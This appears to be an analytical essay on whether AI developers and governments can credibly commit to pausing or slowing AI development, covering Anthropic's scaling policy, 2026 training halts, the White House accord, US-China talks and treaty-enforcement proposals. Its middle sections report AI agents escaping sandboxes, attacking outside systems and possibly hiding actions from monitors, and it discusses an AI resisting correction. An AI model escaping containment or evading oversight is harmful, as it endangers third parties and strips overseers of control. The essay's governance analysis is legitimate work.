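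Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals would probably fail to steal them and governments could steal them only at significant expense. Before releasing one, it had to have experts test it for catastrophic dangers and find none. It left level 4 undefined, but promised to write the tests for that level before training any level 3 model. When it announced the policy, Anthropic warned that level 4 might depend on unsolved research, such as showing from a model's internal workings that it was unlikely to do certain catastrophic things. Taken literally, the promise could have required Anthropic to put off training level 3 models until that research succeeded, and no one knew how long that would take.

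In one footnote, Anthropic said that when it judged how much danger a model added, it would not count what competitors' models already made possible. Otherwise, each company could excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to another company's. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting a British government proposal, Anthropic described the promise to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

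Outsiders had little means of enforcing Anthropic's policy. The company designed the tests with help from independent experts, but it decided whether a model had passed them and could amend the policy through its own formal process.

### The end of Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026, 29 months after making it. Its announcement of version 3.0 (2026) describes the new policy as keeping what had worked, improving the rest, and making the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. The company gave Business Insider a blunter explanation, blaming "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation (quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*).

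In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the most significant change yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The old policy tied each level of capability to the protections needed to keep the risk acceptable. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains safety recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, and risk reports with provision for external review. An appendix covers commitments relating to competitors. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By July the policy was at version 3.4, which still had an appendix on competitors.

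An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post on the EA Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But the employee also conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them to a mast, and had invited him to hold the company to it.

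Both accounts can be true, because the written policy allowed revision while employees gave assurances that went further. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. He adds that some now regard any AI company's safety commitments as worthless, and ask why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't.

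Unlike Ulysses, Anthropic could release itself from its pledge whenever it chose. The pledge was also a clear case of time inconsistency. In 2023 the models that might have triggered a pause did not yet exist, so the promise required little sacrifice and may have won the company some trust. By 2026 a pause could have meant losing its place among the leading developers.

The argument for dropping the pledge is still serious, because a company that pauses alone can raise the total risk of disaster. Suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of building a powerful system first and a careless one has a 40% chance. The careful company's system would cause a disaster 10% of the time and the careless company's 40% of the time, so the total risk is 22%. If the careful company pauses alone, it removes all the danger from its own system, but its chance of being first falls to 20%. The total risk rises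 to 32%, because the careless company now has an 80% chance of being first.

The answer changes if one company's pause may lead the other to pause too. Suppose that when both companies pause, their chances of winning stay the same and the careless company's risk is halved, so the total risk falls to 8%. Pausing first is then worthwhile if the other company is more than about 42% likely to follow. People who agree about everything else in the example can disagree about that likelihood, and Anthropic's critics and defenders seem to. The company's pledge gave little evidence either way, since there is no public record of Anthropic pausing under it.

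### The halts of 2026

Some companies did stop training in 2026, for another reason. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox (a closed computing environment) and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*.

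In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI's broadest halt began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and running them internally. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems to find weak points. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's findings. The agents got out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, although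 OpenAI found no route they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier training 22 days earlier, a delay twice as long as the halt itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports on a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety. Earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

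All of these halts were to repair safeguards, not to think about values. A repair has an obvious end, and the company wants to reach it quickly. OpenAI didn't ask during those 11 days whether anyone should build superintelligent AI or who should control it, and its reasons for stopping didn't require it to. A halt for reflection would have no test that engineers could pass, so a company would find it much harder to know when to resume and could much more easily decide that it had thought enough.

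The halts count against the idea that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop alone, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic waited for its rivals. But each had its own reasons to stop, since a company whose models attack strangers' computers may lose customers or face lawsuits. OpenAI's two halts in training also lasted less than four weeks in total, and the first covered only part of its work, so they were a far easier test than two years of repairs would have been.

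### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, but they had no power to bind their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could bind his company, and on 12 September he published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

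Anthropic thus made an unconditional promise only about letting evaluators in, the step that least hurts its position against competitors. Helping evaluators takes some staff time but doesn't otherwise slow a company down. Coordinating the pace would slow it down, and Amodei left that to an agreement that doesn't yet exist.

Embedded evaluators could still make such an agreement easier to reach. A company that holds back needs to know that its rivals are doing the same, and their press releases are poor evidence of this. Evaluators inside each company could report whether it had begun a forbidden training run. The review at OpenAI suggests that outsiders with good access can find things the company has missed. It also suggests that their role might fall short if a company lets them look for faults but not confirm that it has fixed them.

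On 29 September six companies went somewhat further by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

The companies first set dates when they met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it plans to monitor its models, partly to ensure that they don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and a board committee will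 "aim" to meet by then to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. But each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and the published milestones include no penalty for a bad report. They also don't limit what the companies may build or how fast, so a company with its controls in order could meet every deadline while training its most dangerous model yet.

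### The case against slowing down

Trump objects to slowing AI development because he thinks the technology is overwhelmingly beneficial and wants the United States to lead in it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. He calls it "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people have to watch. The day after the White House announced talks with China on AI, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But in November he told Fox News that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

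The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, claims that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. If he is right, an American pause would weaken the defence without removing the threat. But a lead over China does not protect against American systems. An American company's agents attacked Hugging Face and got into an Australian government data portal.

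Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has a narrower objection. According to ETV Bharat, he implied in September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, a company that finds a problem can hold back its own product, so no agreement is necessary. That is plausible for faults that embarrass the company responsible, and the halts at OpenAI and Anthropic support it. It is less plausible for harms that fall mostly on others or that no single company causes, such as a race that leaves everyone too little time to make decisions.

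VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November called *Superintelligence is Arriving*. He wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a technology a thousand times more capable than they are in every field, and he urged researchers to leave what he called the default path. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, but neither is law yet.

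### The talks between the United States and China

One objection to a national pause is that China might not join it, so talks between China and the United States matter more than their modest contents suggest. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, as a Chinese official confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these private discussions with Trump's public rejection of guardrails.

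On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue with China on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting would take place by November. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both official texts, which match closely except that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". Both describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither government promised to refrain from building anything.

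A warning channel could prevent an accidental war. If AI agents got into Chinese infrastructure the way OpenAI's got into other people's websites, Beijing would need a way to learn that Washington had not ordered an attack. But the channel's value depends on details that the announcements left out. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or only an intrusion, and who would answer at each end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead makes him more willing to talk, but Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

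Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. So the American measure most likely to slow AI development applied only to China and didn't need its consent.

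Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as they were both in charge. Trump has two years left in office, and neither president's successor would have a reason to keep a promise that rests on a personal friendship.

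The next day Bessent described a more specific result, an agreement that neither country will launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the summit mentions it. Neither government has explained which operations count as major or, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, how anyone would monitor compliance. An outside observer would find it very hard to tell whether a general had decided on a strike or merely accepted a machine's recommendation.

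It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as planned, though the presidents' discussion in Shenzhen may count as one. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue begins") that officials had set the next formal session for 27 November and that preparations were under way as part of the trade negotiations. Tying the dialogue to those negotiations gives it regular meetings and senior officials, but disputes over tariffs or chips could also set it back.

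### Promises that depend on rivals

Many of these promises cost little or were never put to a hard test.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Who could check it | Did it depend on rivals? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, requested in 2023 | Six months of progress for the leading developers | Nobody in place | Yes, all key developers were to join | No leading company paused |
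| Anthropic's pledge, 2023 | Possibly a pause of unknown length | Mainly Anthropic | Not at first sight, but Anthropic could revise it | Removed after 29 months |
| OpenAI's halt, September 2026 | 11 days | Mainly OpenAI | No | Over |
| Embedded evaluators | Some secrecy and staff time | The evaluators | No at Anthropic, while OpenAI matched its rival | Promised by both companies |
| White House Accord | Auditors and internal controls | Auditors that the companies hire | No | First deadlines on 31 December |
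| Human control of major military operations | Perhaps slower decisions in war | No known method | Yes | Spoken agreement only |

Making a promise depend on rivals is reasonable, since a company that stops alone may achieve nothing, but the exact condition matters. If every developer adopted the rule that Semafor attributes to Anthropic, each would pause only if it had a significant lead. At most one developer can be well ahead of all the others, so at most one would ever have to pause, and none would if the top two were level. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, close races are also the most dangerous.

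Even a pause by the leading company would be short. If a company is six months ahead and regards three months as a significant lead, it can pause for only three months before its lead shrinks enough to release it from its promise. That might be long enough to repair a sandbox, but it would be of little use to anyone who wanted to reflect on what AI is for.

A rule of pausing if everyone else does would avoid this problem, because all the developers could stop together and keep their positions. But the rule depends on every company taking part. If six companies are each independently 80% likely to do so, each has only a 33% chance that all five others will. If every company expects those odds, perhaps none will move first.

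After Amodei's essay, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise about evaluators within days, which shows that companies can match each other quickly when a promise demands little of them. No company has yet matched a rival's promise to stop training for a long period, because no company has made such a promise that was still in force when keeping it would have hurt the company.

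## What could make a commitment to wait credible

A company or government that won't stop alone might stop if it could see that its rivals had stopped too, or if cheating was unlikely to succeed. Most proposals for creating these conditions concern dangerous AI, but some would also suit a long reflection.

### Checking on rivals

The most detailed plan for verification comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, which might last for decades, until people could build superintelligence safely.

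The draft treaty limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* adds a limit of 10²³ for post-training, the further training of an existing model. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would forbid new models on that scale but let people keep using old ones.

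Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce these limits because large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, which come from a few suppliers. Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the total that would be banned, but only two weeks to reach the total that would trigger monitoring. A small hidden cluster could therefore evade the reporting rule much more easily than the ban.

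Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. After five more years at that rate, 16 chips could do what once took about 3,900. The draft therefore bans research into much more efficient training methods and more powerful AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they think it is necessary. They also think governments could check compliance by interviewing researchers, since at most tens of thousands of people have the right skills.

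A government suspected of a breach would have five days to answer questions. A council, initially just the United States and China, could then demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could launch limited cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence. The council would decide unanimously, so either country could presumably block a finding against itself. The other would then have to act alone or let the breach continue.

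Verification helps mainly by reducing the fear that a rival will move first. If inspections cut the yearly danger of that from 5% to 1%, the chance of success a power would need before defecting in the earlier permanent-prize game would rise from 27% to 44%. But inspections don't make the prize smaller, and they achieve little if nobody is willing to respond to a violation, as with seabed mining.

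Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They admit that progress in AI could weaken it and that the political will for it doesn't exist, and they repeated both points when they published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. The draft mainly restrains training, on the assumption that existing models aren't yet catastrophically dangerous to run, which gets weaker each year. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that were already trained, so a ban on new training wouldn't have stopped them.

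A member could also leave. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the other members may act to stop the departing country from building superintelligence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months. He worries that a country outside the agreement could suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up, and the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months. A shorter notice period lets members respond sooner to such a country, but gives them less time to protect themselves when a partner leaves.

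### Reassurance from the leader

Inspections would do less to calm rivals if one country was about to become far more powerful than all the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure its adversaries if it were that country. The paper aims to prevent a war that rivals might start out of fear, but a long reflection would need similar assurances, because a dominant country could end it at any time.

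In a simple game, a leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. A war now would cost each side 20, and dominance would later be worth 100 to an aggressive leader but nothing to a restrained one. The leader might try to prove its good intentions by spending a large sum in advance. But a restrained leader would pay at most 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 120, because peace would also give it the chance to dominate. The rival therefore couldn't tell from the spending that the leader was restrained.

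A penalty that falls only on a leader that breaks its word can work, but it has to be at least 100. Loss of reputation probably isn't enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might not need anyone's good opinion. A fine might also be too small, because a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

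The task is easier if the rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose it would lose 100 if the leader later used its dominance against it. It should fight now only if it thinks this is more than 20% likely. If it sees a 50% chance that AI can give anyone such dominance, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80% chance that the United States would then abuse it, the combined probability is 24%. Measures that cut the chance of abuse to 60% would lower the combined probability to 18%, which is low enough to prevent the war.

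Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI models should behave. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more control over first strikes and secret weapons programmes. Each measure would be weak alone, and a later government could reverse most of them.

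Under their more speculative options, breaking the commitment would do the United States more harm. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host country would destroy them if it attacked anyone. It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, although both sides would have reasons to learn how to fool them, and rivals would worry about any ordinary weapons it kept. Or it could install switches that would cut off power to its own military data centres if it struck first.

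The nearest precedent for an automatic penalty is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint by one party would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognize the restored sanctions, which shows that even a penalty that is automatic in law depends on governments to carry it out.

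The strongest assurance would be AI systems that couldn't, or reliably wouldn't, help conquer anyone. Developers don't know how to build such systems, and rivals would have trouble confirming that no systems without this restriction existed. Even a perfect guarantee for one system might not last, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. For it to last, each system would have to refuse to work on a successor that lacked the same guarantee.

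If each generation has a 95% chance of passing the guarantee on intact, the guarantee has a 60% chance of surviving ten generations and only an 8% chance of surviving fifty. A 90% chance of surviving fifty would require a failure rate of about 1 in 475 per generation. Fifty generations might not take long during an intelligence explosion. Patell and Guest also warn that a system that protected its guarantee in this way might resist correction when its developers found a dangerous mistake. Someone could use the same method to make malicious principles permanent.

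### The threat of sabotage

Deterrence doesn't require anyone to make a promise. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. They might start with covert sabotage, then launch open cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

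The threat of interference from rivals works by making a bid for dominance less likely to succeed. In the permanent-prize game, a bid is better than waiting only if its chance of success is above 50%. Suppose a bid would have an 80% chance if nobody interfered. If rivals can stop half of all such bids, the chance falls to 40%, and waiting becomes the better choice.

For this to work, rivals have to notice the bid in time and recognize what it is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that they can. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter as much and be much harder to detect. American officials said that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 surprised them. Progress may also come faster than intelligence agencies can report it, and the work may be spread across many laboratories. A government that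 finds spies in a laboratory can't easily tell whether they came to monitor its progress or to steal its secrets.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival is making a bid. Spies detect 80% of real bids, but they also raise the alarm in 10% of the years when there is no bid. Only about 30% of alarms would then be genuine, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack something harmless, such as a new cloud computing service. There would also be a 1% chance each year of a bid that nobody noticed, or about a 39% chance of at least one over 50 years.

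Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of these problems. They want rivals to agree on which projects are unacceptable, build data centres away from cities and develop better ways to verify what the chips are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that governments could also make the system more stable by deliberately making it easier to observe and sabotage each other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is less hopeful about how long such stability could last. If companies learned to protect their projects from covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and a country would have to risk a major war to enforce the rule.

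MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that any such plan assumes rivals can detect and interrupt some stage of AI progress before anyone builds a system smarter than humans. If the decisive step is too small or too sudden, deterrence fails. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that powerful countries would threaten sabotage anyway, so the useful question is how to make those threats less dangerous.

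That is a reasonable defence of deterrence as a way to survive a dangerous decade, but deterrence is less promising for a wait of centuries. Both sides would have a long time to protect or hide their projects, and each would have to keep convincing the other that it would risk war over steps that might look harmless, such as launching a few small probes. Deterrence also provides no way to decide when the wait should end.

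### Promises that wait for enough others

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives assurance contracts as one example of a device that helps people commit themselves. In crowdfunding, for instance, people often pledge money that they pay only if the total reaches a target. A company could likewise sign a promise to pause that takes effect only once enough rivals have signed, so it would never have to pause alone.

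Suppose each of six companies would lose 2 units of value by pausing, but the added safety from each pause would be worth 1 unit to every company. No company will pause unconditionally, because it would lose 2 and gain only 1. If all six pause, however, each gains 6 and loses 2, leaving it 4 better off. A contract that takes effect only when all six have signed gives every company a reason to sign, because if it refuses, no one pauses and it gains nothing.

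Requiring every signature also lets a single company block the pause. The table shows what happens with lower requirements, assuming each company independently has a 90% chance of being willing to sign. The last two columns give the gains when exactly the required number join.

| Signatures required | Chance that the pause takes effect | Gain to each company that pauses | Gain to each company that stays out |
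|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 4 | No company is outside |
| 5 | 89% | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 98% | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1 | 3 |

A lower requirement makes the pause more likely to start, but it also rewards companies that stay out. If companies expected the others to sign anyway, they might become less willing to sign themselves, and the chances in the table would fall.

Countries that stay out of a treaty can keep it from taking effect or benefit from it without contributing, and both have happened. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The United States and China never have, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so the treaty still isn't in force 30 years later. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change didn't require any particular country to join. It took effect in 2005 although the United States, the world's largest economy,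 had refused to join, and the United States benefited from other countries' cuts without making any of its own.

A conditional promise is most useful for starting a delay. Once the delay has begun, each party can again gain by cheating. The contract could allow everyone to resume if one party leaves, which would discourage departures but also let one defector end the delay for all. If the prize is permanent, resuming after a defector has won it would be too late. Conditional promises therefore still need verification and some way to stop a defector.

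### Clauses that are hard to change

A long delay would have to restrain people who never agreed to it, as constitutions are designed to do. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that national constitutions written since 1789 typically last about 19 years. If half of the surviving constitutions failed every 19 years, fewer than 3% would last a century. Some do last far longer, but even the American one is far short of the 10,000 years in MacAskill's first proposal.

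Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton also found that constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, more detailed, and made with more groups taking part. The first finding suggests that making a delay very hard to change may not protect it. When people can't amend a rule that has become intolerable, they may discard the whole document. But a flexible constitution may survive because people amend away the clause its founders most wanted to keep. A constitution's lifespan is therefore only a rough guide to how long one of its promises would last.

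Some constitutions forbid amendments to a few of their clauses. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 rules out any amendment that would affect its protection of human dignity or its basic democratic principles, although its last article allows for a new constitution to replace it. The 1982 constitution of Honduras made its ban on re-electing a president unamendable. But judges could still interpret the ban, and in 2015 they ruled that it didn't apply. The sitting president won a second term two years later.

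Omitting a withdrawal clause can also make a treaty harder to leave. Finke explains that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can't normally withdraw from a treaty with no such clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. The parties can still end the treaty if they all agree. One party may also be able to leave if circumstances it relied on have changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. Finke thinks this might happen if a country outside an AI agreement had a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

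Legal obligations like these don't physically stop anyone from breaking them. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and the United Nations still doesn't recognize its withdrawal as legitimate. Entrenchment makes open defection slower and more embarrassing. That may be enough to deter defection when the reward is small, but it is unlikely to be enough when the reward is permanent.

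### Treaties that AI systems enforce

A written treaty depends on people to enforce it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest having AI systems that rivals design together enforce it instead. Under such a treaty, for example, the United States and China might agree that nobody will send probes to other stars for a century, and that an international assembly will then decide what happens next.

Countries could make a commitment to wait credible by building an AI system to apply its terms. They would first write down the terms and discuss difficult cases, such as whether a telescope beyond Neptune counts as a breach. Once the system was built, each country would inspect the training data, code and chips, because a system secretly loyal to one side would let that side use the treaty to take over. They would also test the system in simulated crises, including some where its makers order it to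 ignore a breach.

Next, the countries give the system control over weapons. They would have to do this gradually to avoid the sudden shift in power that Powell warns about. At first the system might control only the locks on launch sites. As confidence grew, it could take charge of satellites that can detect a launch and weapons that can stop one. Finally, each country gives up its ability to switch the system off unilaterally. After that, a government that wanted to defect couldn't bribe the system, outvote it or replace it at the next election.

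Countries that commit to waiting through AI systems make the commitment credible by giving up the power to override those systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that commitments made this way may be believable only to the extent that humans can't intervene. It also describes the danger of a commitment race, in which rivals bind themselves to incompatible demands. For example, two countries might each hurry to build an AI system that would fight for 60% of the stars whatever its government later said. If both succeeded, their claims would add up to 120%, and neither could back down.

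A milder proposal would leave governments in control. *Treaty-Following AI*, a 2025 working paper by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, describes AI agents that obey their own government but refuse to break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would reason about whether the action was legal. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that this assumes AI can really reflect on legal questions and decide to refuse. A government could also give the forbidden task to a different AI system, or retrain the first one, so its rivals would still need inspectors.

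*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) explains that little holds AI agents to the promises they make each other, partly because people can create and delete agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect. As a remedy, it tests contracts that language-model agents negotiate themselves, but something outside the agents has to enforce these contracts. In a treaty between great powers, the enforcer would have to be stronger than either power, and nobody could appeal to a higher authority if the enforcer misread the text.

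### The danger of a device that works

A mechanism strong enough to hold everyone to a delay could also entrench mistakes in the agreement. An agreement with a 1% chance of collapsing each year probably won't last a century, and neither will its mistakes. If AI enforcement reduced that chance to 1 in 100,000, the agreement would have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, and a serious mistake that nobody could correct would last 100,000 years on average.

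The American constitution of 1787 protected the import of slaves from any amendment until 1808. Congress banned the trade from the first day it could, so the clause worked as its supporters had intended. The clause did limited harm compared with slavery itself, which lasted another 57 years, but only because it had an end date. With a perfect enforcer and no end date, it might have lasted indefinitely.

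An amendment procedure reduces this danger but creates another. Suppose that every century someone proposes one badly needed correction and one harmful change that would abolish the procedure. If the procedure lets through half of the corrections and 1% of the harmful changes, a correction takes two centuries on average, but the chance that a harmful change passes within 10,000 years is 63%. A stricter procedure that lets through 5% of corrections and 0.05% of harmful changes reduces that chance to about 5%, but mistakes then last 2,000 years on average. People can propose a failed correction again, but they can't undo the abolition of the procedure.

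The tools for enforcing a commitment may also arrive too late. An AI system that can interpret a treaty and enforce it against great powers would probably have to be close to AGI, the technology most likely to close the window. Limits built into chips wouldn't need AGI, but Patell and Guest report that the most flexible kind might still take several years to develop. A weaker arrangement would have to hold until one of these tools is ready.

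That weaker arrangement could also prevent the stronger one. MIRI's draft would stop the research needed to build an AI enforcer. If governments exempted that research, someone could build the most dangerous kind of system, and whoever finished first could make it enforce their own rule. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting their ban might be a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Such a project might build the enforcer safely, but until it was finished, the project's members would still need the mutual trust that the enforcer is meant to replace.

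### Who chooses the approved routes

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes an institution that resists every change except those made through approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This is the best answer so far to this conflict, but the institution's founders would still have to decide what counts as a majority and what counts as a good argument.

If 10 billion people and all digital minds could vote, a company could control the result by making 11 billion obedient copies of one mind. The founders could exclude all digital minds, but that might permanently deny a vote to beings with as much at stake as any human. If they limited copies instead, they would have to decide when two similar minds count as one voter. Any of these rules could determine the outcome of votes held thousands of years later.

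Moral arguments need a judge, because an argument can be persuasive without being sound. A judge that relies on a stored copy of the founders' values may mistake real moral progress for drift. If the test is whether an argument convinces most people, whoever has the most persuasive AI can pass it. A panel of philosophers might do better, but somebody would have to appoint them and their successors.

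Finke finds similar problems in conditions for ending a limit on AI. Companies that would profit from the end of a limit would try to satisfy the wording of the condition whether or not the danger had passed, and others might work to keep the limit in force after AI had become safe. Governments could leave the decision to a council of experts, but might then disagree with the council about which risks matter. Finke recommends starting with a fixed period, during which a new organization works out the conditions. This would let people learn more before setting them, but the organization's founders would still choose its members and how it made decisions.

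Founders might choose fairer rules if they chose early. People who don't yet know which rules will favour them have some reason to protect whoever loses, as in the deals about resources that Forethought proposes. Founders could also require several bodies, controlled by different groups, to approve any change. That would make the process harder to capture, but it would give each group a veto over corrections.

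One test of the routes for changing an institution is whether they could have ended slavery in ancient Athens. Suppose the Athenians had built a perfectly stable institution that would change only if the citizens voted for it or the best philosophers found a convincing argument. Slaves could not vote, and the philosophers would probably have included Aristotle, who defended slavery. Slaves had the strongest reason to seek change, but neither route would have let them make their case.

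The Athenians could have added a rule that later generations could extend the vote to more people but never take it away. That would have given the slaves a better chance, but only if the citizens chose to extend the vote to them. The same rule would let a government give the vote to billions of obedient digital minds, and nobody could later reverse the decision.

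## What forms a delay could take, and the objections to each

Anyone who designs a delay has to decide what happens when the people in charge of it disagree. Disagreement would probably prolong the long reflection, and critics fear that the reflection might never end. MacAskill has more recently proposed short, renewable pauses, which would end if the people in charge disagreed. The critics' concern about these is that a pause could end before anyone has learned much.

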